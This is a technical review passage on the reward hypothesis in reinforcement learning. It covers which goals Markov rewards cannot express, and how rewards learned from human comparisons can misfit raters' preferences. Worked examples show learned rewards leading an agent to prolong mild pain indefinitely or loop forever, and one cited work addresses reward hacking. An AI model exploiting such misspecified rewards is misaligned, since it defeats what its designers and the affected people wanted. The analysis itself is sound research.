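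A goal may also be less than a full ranking. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if the designer only wants a particular policy that picks one action in each state, a reward of +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other is enough. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, showed that for tasks of a fixed length, some goals have an optimal policy even though no reward can express them, not even one that depends on the whole history.

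Abel and Ho examine the assumptions behind the theorem, which Abel co-authored. They call the rule for preferring policies "just one choice" and suspect that most of the possibilities remain unexplored. The choice of rule can change how two policies compare. With γ = ½, suppose one policy earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while another earns ½ at every step. The first policy's discounted total is always 1, while the second's is ½, then ¾, then ⅞, approaching 1. Under Bowling and colleagues' rule, the first policy is strictly better because its total is higher after every finite number of steps. If we instead compare the limits, as Pitis's horizon continuity requires, the two are equally good.

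Because of the same rule, a designer does not need all five axioms to rank policies. Suppose the designer ranks histories of equal length by the number of parcels delivered but refuses to compare histories of different lengths, which violates completeness. A reward of 1 per parcel still ranks every pair of policies as the designer does, because the rule compares policies only after the same number of steps. The five axioms are sufficient both for ranking policies and for representing preferences over all lotteries over histories, but only representing those preferences requires all five.

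## Goals that a Markov reward cannot express, 2021 to 2026

Bowling and colleagues' theorem implies that a goal no Markov reward can represent either breaks one of the five axioms or falls outside the theorem's assumptions. Since 2021, several groups have identified familiar kinds of goal that Markov rewards cannot represent, including spending limits, strict priorities and compromises between people.

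A reward can fail to express a goal in two ways. It may make the right policy best but rank some of the others wrongly, or it may be unable to single out the right policy at all. When the designer wants one policy that picks a single action in each state, rewarding those actions makes that policy best, tied with any that differ from it only in states the agent never reaches. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that the reward should also correctly rank the imperfect policies a learning algorithm might find, because the algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a task such as controlling a robot.

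### Pressing different buttons

Abel and colleagues described a task as a set of acceptable policies, each of which picks one action in every state. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies, and no others, are optimal.

Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it presses a red or a blue button. The designer wants it to press a different button in each room and doesn't mind which. If we name the left room's button first, the acceptable policies are red–blue and blue–red. When the robot starts on the left and the discount factor is a constant γ, the value of red–blue is

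(r(left, red) + γr(right, blue)) / (1 − γ²).

The other three values have the same form, so

V(red–blue) + V(blue–red) = V(red–red) + V(blue–blue),

because both sides contain the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones, and if the acceptable policies are both optimal, all four policies are. The same equation rules out the opposite goal, pressing the same button in both rooms.

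So the reward fails to single out the best policies, although it could single out either one of them.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. The designer prefers blue on the right after red on the left, but red on the right after blue on the left. The plant owner's preferences reversed in the same way. Even a discount factor that varies between transitions cannot produce such a reversal.

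Abel and colleagues give a larger example, a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. Skalse and Abate give a general criterion that explains why no Markov reward can express this goal. A set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if each state has a list of allowed actions and the set contains exactly the policies that use only allowed actions. Given such lists, a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, the optimal actions in a state are those with the highest value there, and this value is the same whichever optimal policy the robot follows afterwards. So if always going north and always going east are both optimal, then going north in some squares and east in others is also optimal, which the goal rules out.

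The criterion also rules out goals that require randomness. No Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because any reward that makes this mix optimal also makes it optimal to always play rock.

Some sets of acceptable policies become expressible if the policies in them only need to be better than the rest. Suppose every button policy except blue–blue is acceptable. No reward makes exactly these three policies optimal, but rewarding red more than blue in both rooms makes all three better than blue–blue.

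To find out how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every case, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share they could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike. A designer can check a particular set efficiently with a linear program. It searches for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and give a lower value to every other policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.

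Other ways of stating goals have different limits. Linear temporal logic states goals as conditions on a history, such as eventually reaching a certain state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes the two-room goal as a ranking of policies that this logic can express and Markov rewards cannot. But Markov rewards can also express some rankings that the logic cannot.

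### What the robot would have done

In Abel and colleagues' other counterexample, the designer accepts only one policy, which stays in the left room but would press red if it were ever in the right room. A policy that stays on the left but would press blue on the right produces exactly the same history, so even a reward that depends on the whole history gives both policies the same total. A reward can make the acceptable policy optimal, but not the only optimal one.

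This goal breaks none of the five axioms. Bowling and colleagues explain that it conflicts with their assumption that preferences between policies come from preferences between the histories those policies produce. Pitis's 2019 axiom of the irrelevance of unrealizable actions also excludes such goals. A designer might still care about the unused part of a policy, for example because the robot might later enter the right room by accident. The designer can then include a small chance of this accident in the environment, and the two policies will no longer produce the same histories.

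### Being able to return

Other goals concern what the robot could have done. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. One example is the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to where it started, even if it never does.

Suppose a robot starts in a hallway and can work there or in a storeroom, where it gets more done. In one building the storeroom door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. The designer wants as much work as possible, provided that the robot can always get back to the hallway, so it should enter the storeroom in the first building and stay in the hallway in the second. But if the robot enters and keeps working without trying the door, its history is the same in both buildings, and the same is true if it stays in the hallway. Any reward therefore gives entering the higher total in both buildings or in neither, so no single reward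 can make the right policy best in both.

Within each building, the goal can satisfy all five axioms, but it conflicts with Bowling and colleagues' assumption that a goal ranks histories without reference to the environment. Skalse and Abate proved that, in any one known environment, an ordinary reward can rank all policies as a modal task does. They also proved that if the task really depends on what is possible, no single reward does so in every environment. Abel and colleagues had found a similar problem for sets of acceptable policies: a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

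This matters less if the designer has a complete map, because they can then penalize every state from which the robot could not return. Skalse and Abate object that people use reinforcement learning largely because they don't have such a map. They also think that modal instructions could make robots safer when a simulation is inaccurate. A robot that learned in simulation to avoid unsafe states may go too close to them in the real world, whereas one that learned to avoid states from which it could quickly reach danger has some margin for error.

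### Limits on an average

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, March 2020) discusses constrained Markov decision processes, in which the designer wants to maximize the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others within bounds. Its example is a government choosing how to limit the spread of a virus.

Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show which axioms are violated by goals that a Markov reward cannot express. An agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time. Each of the four possible histories has two totals, which we can think of as the number of parcels a robot delivers and the change in its battery charge.

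| History | Parcels delivered | Change in charge |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | +1 |

The designer wants as many deliveries as possible on average, provided that the battery does not lose charge on average. Option A is an even chance of RL or RR, and option B is LL for certain. A delivers half a parcel on average and leaves the charge unchanged. B delivers one parcel but loses charge, so the designer prefers A.

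An equal mixture of A and RR delivers a quarter of a parcel and gains half a unit of charge. An equal mixture of B and RR delivers half a parcel and leaves the charge unchanged. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the designer prefers the one with B. Mixing both options with RR has reversed the designer's preference, which violates independence.

The goal also violates continuity. Suppose A is the same as before, B is now an even chance of LR or RR, and C is LL. B delivers nothing, but it stays within the limit, so A is better than B and B is better than C. If we mix A with even a tiny chance of C, the battery loses charge on average and the mixture becomes worse than B. So no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Bowling and colleagues print this example with RR as C, which does not work because RR satisfies the limit.

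Because the goal violates independence, no reward can rank all the lotteries correctly, even if it depends on the whole history. It cannot single out the best policy either. The robot does best with A, which it can follow by choosing R first and then tossing a coin. Suppose we try to combine the two totals by giving charge a weight of ½:

- LL: 1 − ½ = ½
- LR: 0 − ½ = −½
- RL: 1 − ½ = ½
- RR: 0 + ½ = ½

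A is now optimal, but so is LL, which always drains the battery. With a larger weight, the robot should always choose RR and never deliver, and with a smaller one, it should always deliver and never charge. Any other reward has the same problem, because a lottery can have the highest expected total only if every history in it has the highest total.

A limit on an average can also make plans unstable. Suppose the robot may choose between A and LL if a coin lands heads, but has to do RR if it lands tails. Before the toss, the designer wants it to choose LL on heads, because the charge gained on tails makes up for the charge lost on heads. If the coin lands heads and we apply the limit only to what can still happen, the designer wants A. Bowling and colleagues call the condition that rules out such changes sequential consistency, and they find it much harder to reject than independence. A defender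 of the limit could reply that it was always meant to cover both outcomes of the toss, so the robot should stick to LL, but then the right choice after heads depends on what would have happened after tails.

### Several objectives

Hamidi and Deacon point out that having several drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed rule may combine them into one number. Skalse and Abate asked which rules a single reward can reproduce. Suppose there are k reward functions with the same discount factor, a policy's expected totals are J₁, …, Jₖ, and a rule ranks all policies using only these totals. They proved that if some Markov reward gives the same ranking, so does a weighted sum of the original rewards, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. The result resembles John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining several people's utilities into one.

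The proof uses the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. The policy's total under any reward is the sum of these numbers weighted by the rewards. If a single reward reproduces the rule, then a small change to the numbers that leaves J₁, …, Jₖ fixed does not change how the rule ranks the policy, so it cannot change the policy's total under that reward. Since this total is linear in the numbers and stays fixed whenever J₁, …, Jₖ do, it must be a weighted sum of J₁, …, Jₖ.

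Three common rules are not weighted sums:

| Rule | Axiom it breaks | Can a Markov reward single out the best policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic: maximize J₁, and use J₂ only to break ties | Continuity | Yes, in a finite environment |
| Worst case: maximize the lowest of the totals | Independence | Not always |
| Thresholds: reach as many targets as possible | Independence | Not always |

A Markov reward can pick out the best policy under the lexicographic rule, but it cannot reproduce the rule's full ranking of policies. Suppose a robot acts once and has three options. A careful action scores 1 for safety and 0 for speed, a fast one scores 0 and 1, and a useless one scores 0 and 0. If safety has absolute priority, the careful action is best, and it also earns the most reward when safety has a weight of 1,000 and speed a weight of 1. Now compare two imperfect policies. The first chooses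 the careful action half the time and the useless one otherwise, so it scores 0.5 for safety and 0 for speed. The second chooses the careful action with probability 0.4999 and the fast one otherwise, so it scores 0.4999 and 0.5001. The lexicographic rule ranks the first policy higher because it is slightly safer, but the reward ranks the second higher because its weighted total is about 500.4 rather than 500. A larger weight corrects this pair, but at any weight the reward misranks other pairs that are closer in safety.

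A Markov reward can also fail to single out the best policy under the worst-case rule. If the robot can choose only the careful or the fast action, its best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives an expected score of ½ for both objectives. A reward makes the coin toss optimal only if both actions have the same reward, and then every policy is optimal. The worst-case rule violates independence because the two actions are equally good under it, but a mixture of them is better than either.

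In the same example, no reward can express the threshold rule if the target for each objective is an expected score of 0.4. Only policies that mix the two actions fairly evenly reach both targets, and no reward can give them a higher expected return than both of the policies that always choose one action.

Skalse and Abate also identify the exceptions. A single reward can reproduce the worst-case rule if one objective always has the lowest total. It can reproduce the threshold rule if no policy moves any total across its target, and the lexicographic rule if the objectives that matter all rank policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

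### Penalties for variance

Designers may also want an agent to avoid risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. A designer can express this caution by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the expected total reward, or by maximizing the expected value of a concave function of the total. These two methods violate different axioms.

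A variance penalty violates independence. Suppose an agent values a gamble at its mean minus twice its variance. It prefers a sure total of 1 to a sure total of 0. By independence, it should then also prefer a one-quarter chance of 1, and otherwise 0, to a sure 0. But that gamble has mean ¼ and variance ¼ × ¾ = 3/16, so it is worth ¼ − 3/8 = −1/8, and the agent prefers the sure 0.

Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the penalty also changes the best policy. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between an action worth 0 and one worth 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of ¼. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is always 1. When the penalty is more than twice the variance, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember its first reward to follow it.

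Bowling and colleagues attribute this example to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and note that a record of the first reward resolves it. With that record, a reward function can make the right policy optimal, but it still cannot rank all policies as the variance penalty does, because the penalty violates independence however much the agent remembers.

### Curved utility and the exponential exception

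Suppose instead that the agent maximizes the expected value of f(G), where G is the total reward of a history and f is a curved function, such as a square root. The four expected utility axioms still hold, since f(G) is a utility over histories, but memorylessness usually fails. With f(G) = √G, the agent may refuse a gamble when it has earned nothing and accept the same gamble when it has already earned a lot. A Markov reward then ranks some policies wrongly, and it may also fail to identify the best policy, because the right choice can depend on how much the agent has already earned.

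There is one important exception. Let G be a plain sum of rewards without discounting, and let

u(h) = 1 − e^(−αG(h)),

where α is positive and a larger α means more aversion to risk. Putting a transition t in front of h adds r(t) to the total, so

u(t·h) = 1 − e^(−αr(t)) e^(−αG(h)).

Since e^(−αG(h)) = 1 − u(h), this becomes

u(t·h) = [1 − e^(−αr(t))] + e^(−αr(t)) u(h).

This has the form that the Markov Reward Theorem requires, with a new reward of 1 − e^(−αr(t)) and a discount factor of γ(t) = e^(−αr(t)). The utility of the empty history is 0, as it should be. A Markov reward can therefore represent this kind of risk aversion for the ranking of all policies, not just the choice of the best one.

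For example, suppose each parcel is worth 1 and α = ln 2, so that e^(−α) = ½. A delivery has a reward of ½ and a discount factor of ½, and a step without a delivery has a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. One delivery gives a return of ½, and two give ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. An even chance of two deliveries or none has an expected return of 3/8, so the agent prefers one certain delivery. Each delivery makes later ones count for less, just as a good day lowered the weight of the next for the correlation-averse person. Apart from the added 1, u is Richard's negative multiplicative form.

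If r(t) is negative, γ(t) is greater than 1. Memorylessness allows this, but Bowling and colleagues' axiom does not. For a goal with both gains and losses, the exception therefore depends on whether we accept factors greater than 1.

If f is smooth and totals can take any value, memorylessness restricts f to linear and exponential functions. Memorylessness requires f(r + G) = a(r) + b(r)f(G) for some functions a and b. Differentiating with respect to G gives f′(r + G) = b(r)f′(G). Adding r to the total therefore multiplies the slope of f by the same factor, b(r), whatever the value of G, so the slope is either constant or exponential.

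Earlier work on planning fits this result. According to *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012), when rewards are undiscounted and never negative, an agent with exponential utility has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

### Why discounting spoils the exception

If the original total is discounted, then G(t·h) = r(t) + γG(h), and

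e^(−αG(t·h)) = e^(−αr(t)) e^(−αγG(h)).

After one step, the agent evaluates the future with αγ in place of α. After n steps, it acts as if its risk aversion were αγⁿ, so it becomes less risk-averse over time.

Suppose an agent with α = 1 and γ = 0.9 can choose between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of 3 and 0. At the start, the sure reward is worth 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63 and the gamble is worth ½(1 − e^(−3)) = 0.48, so the agent takes the sure reward. After ten steps in which nothing happens, its effective risk aversion is αγ^10 = 0.35. The sure reward is then worth 0.29 and the gamble 0.32, so the agent gambles. This reversal violates memorylessness.

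The best policy may therefore depend on the time step. A method that Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel published in 1987 handles this by using a different utility at each step, but the resulting policy changes over time, as *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) gives algorithms for finding the best policy among those that stay the same over time. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that replacing the exact utility with one that is easier to compute can change how these policies rank.

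Skalse and Abate proved a more general negative result, which at first seems to contradict the exception. If two Markov rewards have the same constant discount factor of at least ½, and their discounted totals rank all infinite histories in the same way, then one total equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. So an exponential, logarithmic or quadratic function of one reward's total cannot be the total of another Markov reward with that discount factor.

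We can prove this by comparing sequences. Let b be the transition with the highest original reward and w the one with the lowest. In a sequence made up of b and w, we can choose when b occurs so that it has any share p of the total discounted weight. If γ = ½, for instance, choosing the steps for b amounts to writing a number in binary. For any other transition t, choose p so that the sequence is exactly as good as repeating t forever. Then

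r₁(t) = p r₁(b) + (1 − p) r₁(w).

If the second reward ranks all histories the same way, it must also make this sequence as good as repeating t, so r₂(t) = p r₂(b) + (1 − p) r₂(w). Every transition then has the same relative position between w and b under both rewards, so the two rewards differ only in unit and zero point.

Skalse and Abate were unsure whether the theorem needs γ to be at least ½, but it does need some lower limit. With γ = 0.1, the rewards 0, 1, 2 and the rewards 0, 1, 3 rank all sequences of three transitions identically, because the first step at which two sequences differ always outweighs everything after it. Yet rescaling and shifting one set of rewards cannot produce the other. The restriction matters little in practice, since designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more.

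The exponential exception does not contradict the theorem, which requires the same constant discount factor before and after. The exception starts from an undiscounted total, and its new discount factor varies with the transition. The theorem also covers all conceivable histories. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where each state can be reached in only one way, a reward can reproduce any function of the original total. This is possible because each state there already records the whole past.

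### Principals with different discount factors

A machine may have to serve several people, or principals, who do not discount the future equally. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, starts with an example of one person who has two objectives, work and play. Each day the person does one or the other. A day of play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

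| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, but tomorrow the person faces the same choice. If they recalculate the totals each day, they will keep postponing work and play forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

If the person instead sticks to the ranking they had on the first day, they avoid endless play, but this ranking violates memorylessness. Playing once before working is worth more than starting work immediately (3.20 versus 3.00). Adding a day of play before both plans reverses the order, because playing twice before working is worth 3.18 and playing once is worth 3.20.

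A Markov reward cannot even identify the best policy here, because that policy requires the person to remember whether they have already played. The situation is the same every day, so if playing is optimal on the first day under such a reward, it is optimal on every later day.

Pitis proved that this problem is general. If each principal's preferences, and those of the machine that combines them, must satisfy the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency, then no method of combining preferences can make the machine indifferent whenever every principal is, give every principal some influence, and also work for all principals whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

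The proof begins with Harsanyi's theorem, which requires the machine's value to be a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ with fixed weights. If the first principal is indifferent between two plans and the second prefers one by d, the machine prefers that plan by w₂d. Putting the same action before both plans shrinks the second principal's difference to γ₂d, so the machine's difference becomes w₂γ₂d. But the machine's own discount factor γ must shrink its difference to γw₂d, so γ = γ₂. The same argument with the principals exchanged gives γ = γ₁. The machine can therefore follow both principals only if they have the same discount factor, in which case a weighted sum of their rewards works.

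Letting the discount factor vary between transitions does not resolve the conflict, because the argument applies to each transition separately. Skalse and Abate's theorem avoids the conflict by assuming that all objectives have the same discount factor.

Letting the weights depend on the past avoids the impossibility. Pitis multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor after every step. In the example, both weights start at 1 and become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work on the second day. Starting work is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the person works as planned. The reward now depends on history, and the more patient objective gains relative weight over time. After ten days, the weight of work is about 357 times that of play.

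Whether this is a good compromise depends on how much we value dynamic consistency. Pitis warns that dynamic consistency gives the first day's preferences control over all later ones, and argues that people today should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. Someone who agrees could give up strict dynamic consistency instead. Pitis also considers whether there might be one discount factor that every principal ought to have. If so, a machine could use it for all of them and the impossibility would disappear, but the machine would be overruling what its principals actually want.

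## Learning an additive reward from people whose preferences do not add up

The theorems assume a complete ranking of futures, which designers can rarely write down. For goals such as a graceful backflip or a helpful answer, designers instead use a program to infer the reward from people's choices. The program usually assumes that rewards add up over time. If people's preferences don't add up this way, the program still finds the additive reward that best fits their choices, and an agent that maximizes this reward may do something nobody wanted.

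### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed what became the standard method. A person watches two clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The program then looks for a reward for each observation and action such that the clips' total rewards, R₁ and R₂, predict these choices. The predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is

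1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person is equally likely to choose either of two options with the same total reward. If one option's total is higher by 1, the person chooses it with a probability of 73%, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. The program adjusts the rewards to make the observed choices as probable as possible, while a learning algorithm trains the agent on the current estimate of those rewards.

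Simulated robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. Researchers still use the method. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines predicted rewards for each step of a clip and fits them to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, but its raters give reasons as well as choices.

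Adding up the rewards in a clip assumes separability, and also that people don't care when things happen within the clip. Christiano and colleagues note that they could have included discounting instead. The order of events may hardly matter in a two-second clip, but it can matter a great deal in a longer one.

The formula also needs a measure of how much better one clip is than another. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns 11 or loses 10 with equal chances. People who compare only the outcomes and make no mistakes will rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last. They would give the same ranking if the win were worth 9, but the risky action would then be worse on average than the safe one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use this example to show that error-free comparisons of outcomes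 reveal only an ordinal utility. The Bradley–Terry model gets a cardinal one by assuming that people choose less consistently when the difference in reward is small, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern got theirs from preferences between lotteries.

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward, because adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally. As in the earlier maze example, this constant can determine whether an agent earns more reward by finishing a task or prolonging it. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. For example, a robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on, whereas in the original task the episode would have ended.

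### Scores for whole responses and for single steps

Developers of language models adapted this method. Raters compare two complete responses to the same prompt, and the program learns a single score for each response. This score is a utility over histories. It can depend on how the last sentence relates to the first, so it need not be a sum of rewards for parts of the response.

But a conversation contains many responses. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that the developers of ChatGPT and several other systems treated each response as a separate task, which amounts to a discount factor of 0. This avoids adding scores across a conversation, but it leaves out how a response affects what comes later.

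A score for the whole response still requires transitive preferences. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a two-thirds majority only when the preferred response scores ln 2 more than the other, so A would have to score ln 2 more than B, B ln 2 more than C, and C ln 2 more than A. No scores can do this, because the three differences must add up to zero.

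Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) studied such cycles in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* and proved that the avoidable prediction error of any score has two parts. One comes from responses that the model's internal description fails to distinguish, and the other from conflicts that no score can resolve. A more detailed description reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it exposes more conflicts. In experiments with people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

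These conflicts come from pooling the preferences of people who disagree, though each rater may have a consistent ranking. They therefore need a different remedy from failures of additivity. Adding a record of past waterings made it possible to represent the plant owner's preferences with a reward, but no score can represent cyclic preferences, however much detail is added.

A single score at the end gives an agent little guidance during a long task, so some developers reward each step. They must then make sure that the sum of these rewards represents what they want. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on tasks that involve many images and tools, using a program that checks after every action which subgoals the agent has achieved. If the reward at each step were the total progress so far, a subgoal achieved on step 3 of 10 would be rewarded eight times, while one achieved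 on the last step would be rewarded once.

Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded agents only for changes in progress, apart from penalties for errors. This is the reward u(h·t) − u(h) from the beginning of the report, and a list of achieved subgoals is enough to calculate it. On 500 test tasks, agents trained this way had a completion rate 3.2 percentage points higher than agents rewarded for the level of progress.

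### How a preference for mild endings becomes endless pain

Chen and colleagues knew what the total reward should be, but a program that has to infer step rewards from human comparisons may reward something the raters dislike.

Suppose a machine controls a painful medical procedure, and raters judge records of it by the peak–end rule. They compare a procedure with pain levels of 8 and 8 in successive minutes with one that has levels of 8, 8 and 4. The average of the worst and last moments is 8 for the first and 6 for the second, so they prefer the longer procedure, as most students did in the cold-water experiment. A sum of rewards fits this preference only if

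r(8) + r(8) + r(4) > r(8) + r(8), so r(4) > 0.

If 88% of the raters choose the longer procedure, the best fit is r(4) = 2. After the two necessary minutes, the agent earns 2 for every further minute of mild pain and nothing for stopping. Without discounting, its total grows without limit if it never stops. With a discount factor of 0.9, never stopping earns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, which is still more than the 0 for stopping. No rater wanted this, because under the peak–end rule a hundred minutes at level 4 are no better than one.

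The example assumes that raters follow the peak–end rule exactly, which the colonoscopy patients did not. But the rule seems to affect how people label training data. *PREFAB* (2026), which is about people labeling their own emotions, cites a study by Scharbert and colleagues that found a strong peak–end bias in labels given afterwards.

Using records of equal length would prevent this particular error. If we add a painless minute to the shorter procedure, raters compare 8, 8, 4 with 8, 8, 0 and prefer the second. Then r(0) is greater than r(4), and an agent has a reason to stop the procedure if it keeps receiving r(0) afterward.

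Other errors remain. Under the peak–end rule, 8, 8, 4 is better than 8, 4, 5, because its peak and end average 6 rather than 6.5. Both contain an 8 and a 4, so an undiscounted sum fits this preference only if r(8) is greater than r(5). But raters also prefer 5, 5, 5 to 8, 8, 8, which requires r(5) to be greater than r(8). No undiscounted sum fits both preferences, so the reward the program learns will depend on how often each kind of comparison appears in its data.

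### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

A designer can look for such conflicts by comparing a reward's ranking with a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) measures the agreement with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. When there are no ties, this is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

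In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A lottery with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so this reward ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a cautious person prefers staying parked to the lottery but agrees with the reward's ranking of the other five pairs. The coefficient is then (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

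Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for a simple test task. When they could see the coefficient, their rate of choosing a reward that produced a successful agent rose by 41%, and 82% preferred having the coefficient.

The coefficient assumes that the person's preferences are transitive and that all the futures start from the same distribution of states. It does not assume that those preferences are additive, so a low value may mean either that the designer chose the wrong rewards or that no additive reward fits the preferences. In the pain example, every undiscounted reward that gives levels 5 and 8 different values gets one of the two conflicting comparisons right and the other wrong, so its coefficient for that pair of comparisons is 0. To find out which explanation applies, the designer has to search for the best possible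 reward and check whether it still conflicts with the person's preferences.

### Do raters judge the sum at all?

Even a poor fit does not prove that people's goals are nonadditive, because raters may consider more than what happens in a clip. Suppose a robot is ten steps from the exit of a maze and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it takes two steps toward the exit, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the standard method predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, but most people would surely choose the first, which leaves the robot closer to the exit.

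Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the highest total that the agent can still earn from a state. Moving toward the exit has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and moving away has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4.

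To compare the two models, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and paid small amounts to use the roads. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 (lower is better, and guessing gives 0.69). For a typical choice, the regret model gave a probability of about 57% to the option the person chose, and the summed-reward model gave it about 54%.

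The difference mattered more in training. With small sets of comparisons, the regret model more often produced a nearly optimal agent. With large sets, both models did well, but only because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced agents that did worse than agents acting at random.

These results show that people can have an additive goal and still not judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. They do not count against additive goals, because regret is itself calculated from an additive reward, and the researchers had taught the participants one. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that reason in steps. People may prefer a partial solution that has earned no reward so far because they expect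 it to lead to a good solution.

One way to separate the two issues is to have people compare complete episodes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the two models agree if the episodes begin and end in the same states and the results of actions are certain. Preferences that conflict with the sum would then be better evidence against additivity. But longer records make it harder for the program to work out which steps made an episode good.

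### Mistaking regret for reward

Knox and colleagues (2023) considered the case where people judge by regret but the program fits a summed reward anyway. The program then learns each action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any other. An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards still behaves optimally, because always choosing the best action gives a total of 0 and no behavior can give more.

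Learned advantages contain errors, however. If a small error gives the agent a positive total for following a loop back to the same state, then without discounting it can earn an unlimited amount by repeating the loop, so it never finishes the task. This is the same problem as with the mild pain. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always end the task, even when it should continue.

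The researchers tested this explanation in 1,080 training runs in small grid worlds. Treating the learned advantages as rewards changed the agent's performance in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the best loop correctly predicted whether performance would improve or worsen. The mistake was usually harmless, which may explain why the standard method works so well even though it describes people's judgments poorly. Including steps after the end of the task, with a reward of 0, also brought the learned advantages of the best actions closer to 0.

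### Inferring rewards from people who discount hyperbolically

A program can also infer a reward from people's behavior, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, asked how much behavior reveals about the reward when people do not discount at a constant rate. In their example, someone can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise at the next step for a reward of −16, and receive a reward of 30 at the step after that. The person discounts hyperbolically, so an outcome t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t).

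At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never buy it. The same reward can therefore produce three different behaviors, and a program that assumes the wrong kind of person will infer the wrong reward.

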